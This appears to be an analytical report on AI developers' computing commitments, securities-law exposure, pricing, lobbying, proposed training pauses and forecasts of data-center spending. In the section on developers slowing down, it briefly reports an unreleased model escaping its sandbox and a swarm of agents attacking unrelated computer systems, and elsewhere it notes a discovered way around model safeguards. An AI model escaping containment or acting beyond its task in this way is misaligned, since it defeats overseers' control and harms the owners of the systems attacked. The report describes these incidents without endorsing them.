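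OpenAI's compute plans fell and then rose again, from an average of $175 billion a year in November 2025 to about $120 billion in February and about $171 billion in July. Stan notes that OpenAI presented the February target to the public as a more moderate plan, while the July figure comes from a private presentation for a computing deal. The private number was higher, so OpenAI wasn't exaggerating its plans to the public in this case. Each audience may have seen the number it preferred, with shareholders worried about costs seeing the smaller one and a potential business partner seeing the larger one. Part of the difference may come from what OpenAI counted as compute.

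These deals are among the most prominent in the industry, and ordinary contracts may be more reliable. Still, investors can reasonably treat an "up to" figure as a maximum and rely only on the unconditional part until the contract is signed.

### What securities law punishes

Investors can sue a company more easily over a misleading statement in a prospectus than over one in an interview. Under Section 11 of the US Securities Act of 1933, investors who buy shares in an offering can sue over an important misstatement in the registration statement, which includes the prospectus, even if nobody meant to mislead them. For most other statements, including those in interviews and earnings calls, they rely on Rule 10b-5 and must show that the speaker knew the statement was misleading or was reckless about it.

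Anthropic's statements became more cautious as its legal risk increased. In September 2025, when the company was private, its finance chief, Krishna Rao, described "exponential growth in demand across our entire customer base" in a funding announcement (Anthropic, 2025). The following June, the company announced its draft filing in a short notice under a rule that limits publicity before an offering, and didn't mention revenue or growth. In its prospectus, a year after Rao's statement, the company said it "must" expand revenue rapidly to pay for its commitments, as Kahn reports. Investors needed both Rao's statement and the one in the prospectus, though the two don't contradict each other.

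Incentives also shape the warnings in a prospectus. A company's lawyers have good reason to list every risk they can think of, because a missing warning can lead to a lawsuit, while an extra one does little harm. A warning is therefore evidence that something could happen, but weak evidence of how likely the company thinks it is. Mowshowitz finds much of Anthropic's prospectus repetitive and thinks the company plays down the dangers of its own technology.

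The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 gives forecasts special protection. A listed company will usually win a private lawsuit over a forecast if it identified the statement as a forecast and gave meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. It can also win if the investor can't prove that the speaker knew the forecast was false. Courts also usually dismiss legal claims over vague praise, such as Jassy's description of the opportunity as "extraordinary."

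This protection doesn't cover statements about the present, financial statements prepared under standard accounting rules, or forecasts made in an initial public offering, and it doesn't stop the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) from bringing a case. Jassy's $1 trillion forecast is probably protected. His statement that customers were taking new capacity almost as fast as Amazon installed it is about the present, so Amazon could be liable if he knew it was false. Anthropic couldn't use the protection for its share sale, but it can use it for forecasts on future earnings calls. Now that the company is listed, its executives may be able to make bolder forecasts at less legal risk.

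Leaving something out is harder to punish than making a false statement. The US Supreme Court decided in *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024) that silence alone doesn't break the main part of Rule 10b-5, although a half-truth can. Section 11 is stricter, because it also covers required information that a company omits from its registration statement. Oracle's bondholders sued the company in January 2026, alleging that when it sold $18 billion of bonds, it should have said how much more it would soon need to borrow for its AI data centers.

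The best-known US enforcement cases over AI claims concern whether a product used AI as its seller described. In March 2024, the investment advisers Delphia and Global Predictions agreed to pay $400,000 in total after the SEC accused them of exaggerating their use of AI. In April 2025, the SEC and federal prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, who had raised more than $42 million. They alleged that Nate claimed its AI handled purchases that workers were completing by hand. It is much easier to prove that a product didn't work as described than that an executive didn't believe a forecast for 2030.

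An older case involving Nvidia is closer to the current dispute. In 2022, the company paid $5.5 million to settle SEC charges that it had not told investors how much cryptocurrency mining had contributed to the growth of its gaming business. The sales were real, but investors couldn't tell that the growth depended on a volatile market, and miners' demand later collapsed. The penalty was tiny for a company of Nvidia's size. A chip supplier could make a similar omission about AI by not disclosing that customers were buying its chips with money it had provided, although Nvidia now publishes much more about its support for customers.

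### Testing the charge of bias

An executive's interest in a claim makes the claim weaker evidence, but it doesn't make it false. Suppose investors think there is a 50% chance that demand exceeds supply. A neutral observer would report a shortage 95% of the time when there is one and 10% of the time when there isn't, so that report should raise investors' estimate to about 90%. An executive who owns shares might report a shortage every time there is one and 90% of the time when there isn't, so the executive's report should raise the estimate only to about 53%. Investors would then need other evidence, but they would be wrong to treat the executive's claim as a sign of weak demand.

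Critics can also have a financial interest in what they say. Michael Burry disclosed bets against Nvidia's shares in the same month that he criticized how technology companies account for the depreciation of their chips. Such bets gain value when the share price falls, so he had an interest in other investors believing him, though his argument could still be right.

Past forecasts are a better test than motives, and several of the companies' forecasts turned out to be too low:

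| Forecast | Company's forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's revenue in 2025 | $10 billion | $13 billion |
| Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 | $10.9 billion | $11.6 billion |
| Anthropic's operating profit in that quarter | $559 million | $974 million |
| Azure's growth in the third quarter of 2026 | About 45% | 48% |

The two Anthropic forecasts come from figures the company reportedly shared with investors, which Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* summarizes. Rao's claim of "exponential growth" also held up, since Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 12 times what it was a year earlier.

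These successes are weaker evidence for the long-term claims. Investors like companies that beat their forecasts, so executives have a reason to set a low target for the next quarter. Scott Richardson, Siew Hong Teoh and Peter Wysocki found in *The Walk-down to Beatable Analyst Forecasts* (2004) that analysts tend to start the year too optimistic and end with targets companies can beat, especially when the company or its managers are about to sell shares. An executive could therefore help the share price by being too cautious about next quarter and too optimistic about 2030.

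Forecasts of AI's abilities have also been both too low and too high. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts put the chance of AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at about 9%. Forecasters with excellent records on other questions put it at about 2%. AI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. Most of these people had little to gain from pessimism, and the optimists in the industry were closer to the truth. But Amodei said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and most companies were far from that six months later.

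To separate bias from sincere belief, we can look at what people do with their own money. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes an offering in which existing shareholders were selling only 2.9% of the shares and the company the rest. That is some evidence that insiders expected the price to rise. It would be stronger if they kept most of their shares once they were completely free to sell. Internal documents would also help. If Amazon's private demand forecasts were much lower than Jassy's public ones, for example, that would suggest deliberate exaggeration.

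People can sincerely expect demand to last and still be wrong, so their actions can't tell us whether it will. Cloud companies could provide better evidence by publishing how much of their capacity paying customers use, including capacity on older chips. If Jassy is right, Amazon's servers should stay busy as new data centers open, and customers should renew their contracts without large discounts. If the shortage led customers to order more than they needed, cancellations should rise as soon as chips become easier to get.

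Investors can also compare the views of people who know the same facts but have different incentives. Lenders study many of the same contracts as shareholders, but they gain little if AI revenue grows faster than expected and lose money if a borrower fails. Their growing worry about Oracle is therefore harder to dismiss than that of a short seller, who profits when the share price falls.

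## Effects on products, lobbying and willingness to slow AI development

Large computing bills could affect what AI developers do as well as what they say. OpenAI and Anthropic make a useful comparison because both have committed to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on computing power, but they sell to different customers and often disagree about regulation. If the commitments determined their behavior, the two companies would act alike.

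### Prices and usage limits

A take-or-pay contract changes which price is most profitable. Suppose a developer can sell either 50 hours of computing at $5 an hour or 90 hours at $3, and each hour costs it $3:

| How it gets computing power | Profit from 50 hours at $5 | Profit from 90 hours at $3 |
|---|---|---|
| Rents only the hours it sells | +$100 | $0 |
| Has already reserved 100 hours | −$50 | −$30 |

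A developer that rents servers by the hour should charge $5, while one that has reserved 100 hours should charge $3, because using more of those hours costs it nothing extra. Such commitments should lower prices and loosen usage limits, but only while servers are idle. If customers wanted 150 hours at $5, the developer with 100 reserved hours would sell them all and could charge more than $5.

Developers have mostly been short of computing power, and the limits they put on their products are consistent with that. In August 2025, Anthropic added weekly limits to its Claude subscriptions after some people ran its coding tool around the clock. In March 2026, OpenAI announced that it would close Sora, its video app, reportedly in part to free computing power for other products. Anthropic loosened its limits at quiet times, doubling them on its paid individual plans in the last week of December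 2025, when many offices were closed, and outside the busiest hours for two weeks in March 2026. A company with fixed computing costs would do this, just as hotels discount empty rooms.

Changes in list prices are harder to interpret. Anthropic cut the price of its Opus model by two-thirds in November 2025, and a few weeks later OpenAI charged 40% more for GPT-5.2 than for the model it replaced. Both companies had large commitments at the time. The cost of running each model and competition with Google are simpler explanations.

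Minimum-spend contracts are more clearly linked to computing costs. Kahn describes Anthropic's discounts for multi-year contracts as a response to having fixed costs while its customers are free to leave. Software companies without server bills to cover have sold discounted annual contracts for decades, so Anthropic might have offered something similar anyway. But its fixed costs give it an unusually strong reason to accept lower but more predictable revenue.

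### Advertising and release dates

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026, for American users of the free and cheapest paid plans. Chief executive Sam Altman had called advertising "a last resort" in 2024, before OpenAI signed most of its computing contracts. That sequence doesn't prove that the contracts changed his mind, and not every AI company has turned to ads. Anthropic promised in the same month to keep Claude free of them.

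The two companies' customers explain the difference better. Only about 5% of ChatGPT's weekly users were paying for it in mid-2025, so OpenAI had hundreds of millions of people it could show ads to. Anthropic gets most of its revenue from businesses that pay by usage. OpenAI would have a reason to run ads even if it rented every server by the hour, because answering free users' questions takes computing power it could otherwise sell.

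OpenAI's early advertising revenue was tiny compared with its planned spending on computing power. In March, the company said its ads were bringing in more than $100 million a year at their current pace. Its plans at the time implied spending about $120 billion a year on computing.

Competition seems to influence when companies release models more than their spending commitments do. In December 2025, Altman told staff to put off work on advertising and concentrate on improving ChatGPT, because Google had just released a strong rival, Gemini 3. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 less than two weeks later. Its willingness to delay a new source of revenue suggests that it was not desperate for money to pay for servers.

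Anthropic held back a model that customers would have paid for. It offered Claude Mythos only to about 200 vetted organizations because of the model's cybersecurity abilities, according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a June 2026 essay. Holding it back probably cost Anthropic less than it would have if servers were plentiful, since the company could use the same servers to sell other models. Anthropic released another powerful model, Fable 5, on June 9, eight days after confidentially filing for its share sale. A new flagship model would have helped the sale, but the dates alone don't show that Anthropic timed the release for that reason.

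### The dispute over a federal backstop

Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, said at a Wall Street Journal conference on November 5, 2025, that the company wanted banks, private equity firms and perhaps the government to help finance its chips. A federal "backstop", or guarantee, could make borrowing cheaper and let the company borrow more against the same equipment. Later that day she wrote on LinkedIn that OpenAI was not seeking a government backstop for its infrastructure commitments and that the word had "muddied the point".

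David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, replied on November 6, "There will be no federal bailout for AI." If one leading developer failed, he wrote, others would take its place. He added that he didn't think anyone had asked for a bailout, and that the administration wanted to make permits and power generation easier. Altman wrote the same day that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centers, and that taxpayers shouldn't rescue companies that make bad decisions.

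OpenAI's commitments give it a reason to want guarantees, because its landlords have to borrow to build for it. Friar may have chosen a word carelessly, but the problem she described was real. Nvidia's guarantee for the Ohio campus, signed nine months after the dispute, addresses the same problem.

OpenAI had asked for related help before she spoke. In an October 27 letter to the White House, it proposed grants, loans or loan guarantees for American manufacturers of equipment and materials that the industry needs. Altman later said that guarantees for chip factories were different from guarantees for OpenAI's own data centers. The distinction is fair because many companies would buy from the factories, but OpenAI would be one of the largest buyers, so the support would still make its plans cheaper.

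### Tax credits, permits and electricity

The October letter also asked the government to extend a 35% tax credit for chip factories to AI data centers, servers and electrical equipment. If the whole cost of a $35–40 billion site qualified, the credit would be worth about $12–14 billion. Most of that money would go to OpenAI's landlords, and OpenAI would benefit only if they charged it less rent. The existing credit covers only projects that begin construction by the end of 2026, so Congress would have to set a later deadline as well as broaden the credit.

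A July 2025 tax law already lets data-center owners deduct the full cost of equipment in the year they start using it. On $100 billion of servers, a profitable company taxed at 21% saves $21 billion at once. If it had to spread the deductions evenly over five years, the savings would be worth about $17.5 billion today at a 10% discount rate, so the rule is worth about $3.5 billion to the company. Hyperscalers benefit far more than OpenAI, which has no profit to tax. The rule also applies to tractors and machine tools, so AI companies can't have been its only supporters.

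The industry received much of what it wanted on permits before the backstop dispute. An executive order in July 2025 told federal agencies to speed up approvals for large data centers. It also told the Commerce Department to start an initiative to support such projects financially, with loan guarantees among the options. Sacks's promise not to bail out a failing developer therefore did not rule out federal help with construction.

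Electricity has become a harder political issue because households worry that they will pay for the new power plants. In March 2026, companies including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed a White House pledge to pay for the power their data centers need. A company that has promised to rent a building from 2028 loses money if the grid connection comes late, so it might agree to pay for the power to get connected sooner. It would want a quick connection even if it only hoped to build there, but it could then go elsewhere more easily.

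### Political spending

Computing commitments do not determine developers' politics, since money linked to OpenAI and Anthropic has gone to opposing sides of the debate over AI regulation. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state regulation of AI, raised $125 million in 2025. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave as an individual. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards.

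The two groups disagree most about preemption, meaning a federal law that stops states from making their own rules. A developer with large fixed costs might want preemption, since a single state could otherwise delay a product nationwide. But the donors who funded opposition to regulation have not gotten the federal law they wanted. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, and states have led AI regulation so far, as Lotz (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, according to Parekh, and calls for new restrictions are growing.

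### What a waiting period would cost

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to slow automated AI development. They were concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then help build even better ones. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law with five principles. One would require a developer that had trained a much stronger model to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next one.

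Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the year after September 2026, or between $11.6 billion and $17.4 billion over 60 to 90 days if the payments are even. Waiting would delay only the extra help that the new model would give the developer's researchers, who could keep working with older models. The developer could still sell both its existing models and the new one, so the payments owed during that time are not the cost of waiting.

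If the new model would make research s times as fast, a wait of W days delays the next model by:

W × (1 − 1/s)

Suppose the new model speeds up research by 25%, so that s is 1.25. In a 60-day wait, the researchers do work that would have taken 48 days with the new model, so they lose 12 days. In a 90-day wait, they lose 18 days. If the new model doubled their speed, they would lose 30 days in a 60-day wait and 45 days in a 90-day wait.

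The smaller effect seems more realistic for a single model. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). If three new models had contributed equally to a doubling, each would have increased the pace by about 26%.

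To put a price on the delay, suppose the next model will add $20 billion a year to Anthropic's revenue, which was $68 billion a year at its third-quarter pace. The table compares the waiting period with stricter rules, in billions of dollars:

| What the rule stops | Delay to the next model | Revenue lost in a 60-day wait | Revenue lost in a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help from a new model that speeds up research by 25% | 12–18 days | 0.7 | 1.0 |
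| Help from a new model that doubles research speed | 30–45 days | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| All work on the next model | 60–90 days | 3.3 | 4.9 |
| All work on the next model and all sales | 60–90 days | 14.5 | 21.7 |

A company with Anthropic's cash could easily afford the first three rows. The last would be far more serious, because the company would have no revenue but would still have to pay its bills. But a rule on research wouldn't require it to stop selling any of its products.

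Computing commitments make profit fall further when a company loses revenue. In the third quarter, Anthropic earned $1.70 in revenue for every dollar it spent on compute. If it could scale all of its compute spending with sales, losing $1.0 billion of revenue would cut its compute costs by about $0.6 billion and its profit by about $0.4 billion. Under take-or-pay contracts, it saves almost nothing, so its profit falls by nearly the full $1.0 billion.

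During a server shortage, however, Anthropic could use any servers freed by a pause in training to serve customers and rely less on expensive short-term contracts. A short pause might even raise its profit at first. That would no longer be true in a glut, when nobody would need the freed servers.

The larger risk is losing customers to rivals that don't wait. If Anthropic slowed down alone and lost 10% of its business, it would lose $6.8 billion a year, far more than the waiting period itself costs in the first two rows. It might also have to cut prices to win customers back. An industry-wide rule would largely remove the risk of losing customers, at least to domestic rivals.

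Waits also add up over several generations of models. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks a 60-to-90-day rule would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives that median estimate and also estimates that the rule would delay AI capable of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Both estimates are very uncertain and assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every improvement in a model.

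### How far developers have slowed down

OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models in the summer of 2026, despite commitments of hundreds of billions of dollars. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on August 18 that the company had paused the work and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Heath's report shows that the delay began before September, the date Lotz gives. OpenAI's revenue still rose by nearly 50% in the third quarter because customers could keep using its existing models.

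That pause followed an incident, so it is weak evidence that OpenAI would slow down before something went wrong. In September, Altman told staff that OpenAI was open to slowing development if other leading developers did too, according to a Bloomberg report summarized in Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026). A few days later he said that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) describes a similar appeal for outside limits.

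Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, implied that the company would pause training if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. Anthropic removed that commitment in February 2026. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that it made no sense to make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* argues that Anthropic's investors and computing contracts had made such a promise impossible to keep. The dates only partly support this, because Anthropic signed most of its computing contracts after it dropped the promise, and those contracts can't have caused the decision. Competition, the reason Kaplan gave, is a better explanation. The contracts may still make it harder to bring the promise back.

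By September, Amodei had become more worried. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors. He also cited an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He committed Anthropic to taking one step alone, giving outside evaluators access similar to that of employees. Limiting the pace of development would require coordination among companies, some of it legally difficult without government support, and eventually agreements with other countries.

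Anthropic took the same position in its October prospectus. According to Mowshowitz, the company told investors that it would accept the evaluators but that the rest of the plan had to apply to the whole industry. The prospectus also warned that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). An investor who read both passages would have learned that Anthropic considered the danger serious and didn't plan to slow down alone.

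On November 30, five weeks later and eleven days after its shares began trading, Anthropic went slightly further. It delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and adopted an experimental 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

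Lifland's estimates suggest that the sacrifice was modest. The six-week delay would push back dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, because other research continues, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. But if Anthropic kept up the 14-day wait, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Anthropic's wait is between a sixth and a quarter of the one it wants the law to impose on everybody. The gap is a fair measure of how much more restraint Anthropic will accept when its competitors face the same rule.

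Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day the delay was announced, closing at $106.45. The week before, according to Parekh, they had fallen below their $83 offering price. Other news may have contributed to the rise, and some buyers may have hoped that new rules would protect Anthropic's position. Still, the rise is some evidence against the view that shareholders would make even a short delay impossible.

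### Safety rules and regulatory capture

Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", the term for an industry shaping regulation to benefit itself. The charge is plausible for some parts of the plan. Risk assessments, licensed testers and resident evaluators would cost a large company a tiny share of its revenue, but a start-up might struggle to pay for them. The effect on start-ups would depend on where the law set its thresholds. If the law covered only the most powerful models, it would affect few start-ups before they could raise billions of dollars.

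A common limit on the pace of AI development could also make the existing companies more profitable. Anthropic spent about $6.5 billion on computing power for research and other uses in the first half of 2026. If every developer could cut this computing by a tenth without falling behind, Anthropic would need about $650 million less of it, nearly as much as its operating loss for the period. It couldn't cancel the servers immediately, but it could sell the spare computing time to customers. Each model would also stay competitive for longer. Amodei is fairly open about this advantage in his September essay, where he writes that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

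Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that Amodei's company was winning the race it wanted to slow. He grants that the worry about AI may be sincere and agrees that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but he doesn't want the industry to police itself. Altman and Elon Musk responded favorably to the September proposal. Their support makes it less likely that the plan favors Anthropic alone, but Amodei, Altman and Musk all run companies that would be established players under the new rules.

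Other details of the plan are hard to explain as an attempt at capture. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as saying that federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to be stricter in most areas. Amodei also says that complying with the law shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits. A company that mainly wanted protection would ask for the opposite on both points. The waiting period could also hurt the leading company, because rivals with weaker models could use the time to catch up.

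OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day as Amodei's second essay, made a similar but less specific proposal. It called for shared safety standards and limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but also said that building smarter AI was imperative. Neither company proposed a general halt, which Amodei called "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

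Lifland criticizes the plan as too weak. He wants AI research to pause as soon as possible while governments negotiate internationally, and thinks making advanced AI safe will take many years. If he is right, a 90-day wait is far too short, though it is a length that companies with large financial commitments can afford. But Amodei would also propose a short wait if he believed that one or two extra years would be enough and that China was close behind. We can't tell from the proposal alone whether those commitments or these beliefs matter more.

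### Whether suppliers and lenders can force or prevent a pause

A take-or-pay contract obliges the developer to pay for servers, but not to train anything on them. Under the published terms, Anthropic can leave the servers idle or use them for customers as long as it pays Google, Amazon and Microsoft their minimums. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* says the contracts are written on the assumption that nobody will ever stop. That is true of the spending, but it overstates the suppliers' control over research.

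Suppliers that own shares in Anthropic can't easily outvote its managers. Anthropic's strategic business partners mostly hold Class N shares, which normally carry no votes, according to its prospectus. A company controlled by the founders has 50.1% of the votes on most matters. A trust whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic can elect a majority of the board. The law requires directors to balance shareholders' interests against the company's public mission. These arrangements would give managers unusually strong legal protection if they decided to slow AI development.

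Suppliers that invest in an AI company have more influence through money they haven't yet paid. Up to $50 billion from Amazon and Google depends on Anthropic meeting targets, which a long pause could make it miss. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) points out that the same companies appear among Anthropic's suppliers, shareholders and lenders, so one disagreement could affect several contracts at once.

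A supplier can interrupt a developer's work more easily than it can make that work continue. SpaceX, for example, could use the 90-day exit clause in its first contract with Anthropic. Amazon's standard cloud agreement lets it suspend a customer whose use creates a security risk, though Anthropic's negotiated contract may differ. Few suppliers would want to use such powers against a customer that pays them billions of dollars a year.

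Amazon did contribute to an interruption in Anthropic's sales in June, though not through its contract. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, Amazon's chief executive told the White House about a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's two newest models, and at least five other companies raised concerns within a day. On June 12 the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using the models. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it had to withdraw both models worldwide until July 1. The order stopped sales of existing models, whereas a waiting period would restrict research on new ones.

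Lenders are further removed from developers' decisions. Landlords do much of the borrowing for data centers, and their lenders want the rent paid on time but have no obvious right to direct the tenant's research. If a developer missed payments and asked for easier terms, the lenders would gain bargaining power. They might then insist that it spend its remaining cash on serving customers instead of training, which would slow research for a reason unrelated to safety.

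A pause required by law might not reduce a developer's data-center bills. Contracts often excuse a party that can't perform because of a government order, but many don't excuse it from paying. A rule that limited training would leave the servers usable for customers, so a developer would struggle to argue that they had become worthless. Unless its contracts say otherwise, the developer would keep paying. A legislature that wanted a long pause might therefore give companies notice, so their next contracts could allow for limits on training.

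## What a slowdown in spending would do to the companies

A slowdown in data-center spending can mean slower growth or a fall in spending. Most forecasters expect slower growth, which alone would hurt some suppliers. A fall would hurt many more companies, and the cause of the fall would determine which got into trouble first.

### Slower growth and falling spending

In July 2026, the Swiss bank UBS forecast that hyperscalers' capital expenditure would rise by 76% in 2026, by 25% in 2027 and by 6% in 2028, according to Masoni (2026), in *Analysis-Among AI crowd, some investors position for slower hyperscaler spending growth*. Only the 2026 total, $673 billion, comes from UBS. The other amounts follow from its growth rates, in billions of dollars:

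| Year | Capex | Increase over the previous year | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 382 | – | – |
| 2026 | 673 | 291 | 76% |
| 2027 | 841 | 168 | 25% |
| 2028 | 892 | 50 | 6% |

Hyperscalers spend more every year in this forecast, but the increase is 42% smaller in 2027 than in 2026, and another 70% smaller in 2028.

Some suppliers depend mainly on the yearly increase in data-center spending. ASML, for example, makes machines for chip factories. A factory that can already make enough chips for this year's data centers needs more machines only if it has to make more chips next year. If demand for the machines were proportional to the yearly increase in spending, it would fall by 83% in two years while spending reached a record. The real fall would be smaller, because factories also replace old machines and make chips for phones and cars. Economists call this dependence on growth the accelerator,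 and John Maurice Clark described it in *Business Acceleration and the Law of Demand* (1917).

Nvidia's sales depend more on the level of spending, so they could keep growing under UBS's forecast, but its shareholders might lose money. If they paid for profit growth of 25% a year and got 6%, profit after three years would be 39% lower than they expected. Investors also tend to pay less for each dollar of profit when a company grows slowly. Alexis Bossard, a fund manager who had already sold some chip stocks, told Masoni that an end to the increases in spending would be a relief for hyperscalers and a bad sign for chipmakers.

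UBS's forecast for 2026 soon looked too low compared with the companies' own plans.

### Newer forecasts

Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, made a much larger revision in December. It now expects neoclouds to spend $754.8 billion from 2027 to 2030, down from $1.27 trillion, according to 中财网's *AI新云数据中心资本开支将砍40% 增长前景大幅下修* (2026). The $1.27 trillion must be the old forecast rather than the size of the cut, because $754.8 billion is 40.6% below it, which matches the reported cut of about 40%. Neoclouds would spend about $129 billion a year less than previously forecast. Bloomberg Intelligence also lowered its forecasts for Microsoft by 11% and for Amazon by 2%.

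| Forecast | Companies | 2026 | 2027 | Later years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UBS (July) | Hyperscalers | $673 billion | Up 25% | Up 6% in 2028 |
| Fitzgerald (October) | Four largest spenders | $720–740 billion | About $1 trillion | – |
| Consensus cited by Apollo (December) | Hyperscalers | About $1 trillion | Much slower growth | About $2 trillion by 2030 |
| Bloomberg Intelligence (December) | Hyperscalers and neoclouds | – | Up about 40% | Up by a high single-digit percentage in 2028 |

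None of these forecasts shows total spending falling. Even the consensus that Apollo cites implies average growth of 19% a year through 2030.

Nvidia expects its revenue to grow by 75% next year, while Bloomberg Intelligence expects capital spending by Nvidia's main customers to grow by 40%. Both forecasts can be right if Nvidia takes a larger share of that spending or sells much more to governments and other businesses. Masoni reports that the investment research firm Empirical Research noticed a similar mismatch in July. Hyperscalers then raised their budgets, which closed part of the gap, and they would probably have to do so again.

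### Who can stop spending

A hyperscaler that builds less has more cash almost immediately. Alphabet's operations generated about $42.3 billion in cash in the third quarter, and it spent $51.4 billion on capex. If it had spent a fifth less on capex, its free cash flow would have been about plus $1.2 billion instead of minus $9.1 billion. Its profit would hardly have changed at first, but it would later have lost sales because it lacked capacity.

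How much Alphabet can cut depends on what it has already ordered. Fitzgerald reports that Alphabet had $924 billion of purchase commitments at the end of September and another $152 billion of obligations, mostly leases that hadn't begun.

Hyperscalers can leave early-stage projects quickly. In February 2025, TrendForce's *Microsoft's Rumored Data Center Lease Cuts Spark Concerns, Alarm Taiwan's Server OEMs* (2025) relayed reports that Microsoft was dropping leases for a couple of hundred megawatts. A month later, analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen said Microsoft had withdrawn from more than 2 gigawatts of projects in six months (Li, 2025, *Microsoft Said to Cancel Data Center Projects Totaling Over 2GW of Capacity*). At current prices, sites of that size would cost $70–80 billion. Cancelled leases are weak evidence that customers have lost interest. The analysts thought Microsoft had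 more capacity than its demand forecast required, but by October its finance chief was describing a shortage.

| Party | What it can cut quickly | What it still owes |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers | Sites and servers they haven't ordered | Payments on signed orders and leases |
| Neoclouds | New sites | Loan payments, and rent on buildings |
| AI developers | New contracts, hiring and marketing | Take-or-pay minimums: $70.7 billion for Anthropic in the year after September 2026 |
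| Chipmakers | Share buybacks and some orders with suppliers | Much of Nvidia's $279 billion of supply orders, and any payments under its guarantees |

### If borrowing costs rise

Weaker companies are already finding it harder to borrow. New AI debt worldwide fell from $113 billion in June 2026 to $23 billion in September, according to Parekh. Borrowing varies from month to month, so this comparison exaggerates the trend, but Masoni reports that investors' orders for new bonds also fell, from nearly five times the amount on offer in February to less than twice in July. By December, some of CoreWeave's bonds yielded around 18% (Prior, 2026, *Bloomberg Intelligence Slashes Neocloud Spending Outlook 40%*).

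Higher interest rates affect neoclouds first because they borrow before they earn. CoreWeave had about $46.9 billion of debt at the end of September. In the third quarter, it made $207 million in operating profit but owed $846 million in interest (Dina, 2026, *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*).

The neocloud in the earlier example, which borrowed $800 million at 9%, could survive an 18% fall in rent. If it had to pay 18% interest, it would keep only $14 million a year after loan payments and could not survive a fall in rent of slightly more than 4%. Higher rates don't usually change the payments on existing fixed-rate loans, so they mainly stop new projects.

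CoreWeave has turned to other sources of money. Its finance chief, Nitin Agrawal, said it wouldn't sell more unsecured bonds from the parent company through 2027 at current yields. The company expects about $9 billion of prepayments and deposits from customers within three months, and it plans a loan backed by customer contracts at 7% to 7.5%. The trading firm Jane Street is also investing $3 billion in CoreWeave's shares, 中财网 reports. CoreWeave still plans capital spending of $37–39 billion this year. Customers who pay in advance are in effect lending to CoreWeave, and they could lose some of that money if it failed.

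Chipmakers would lose orders next. If 30 cents of each dollar goes to Nvidia's main processors, as in Bernstein's breakdown, the cut in Bloomberg Intelligence's neocloud forecast would reduce Nvidia's sales by up to about $39 billion a year. That is less than the $100 billion or more of demand that Martin thinks Nvidia can't meet next year, so Nvidia could probably sell those chips to other buyers with the buildings and electricity to use them.

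AI developers would get less new capacity than they had planned and might pay more for it, because their own customers would still want to buy their services. Hyperscalers would gain some of the neoclouds' customers. On December 7, the day the new forecast became public, shares in Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta rose 0.7% to 5.1%, according to Prior, while shares in CoreWeave, Oracle, Nebius and another neocloud, IREN, fell.

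Hyperscalers would be less safe if investors began to doubt the returns on AI itself. The Bank for International Settlements warned in June that disappointing returns could make lenders withdraw suddenly and lead to a long bust. The four largest spenders have little free cash flow to replace that lending, so some would have to build more slowly.

### If customers buy less

If businesses bought less AI than expected, developers would suffer first, because many of their customers can leave at short notice. A developer would still owe its landlords the agreed minimum, but it could stop signing new contracts.

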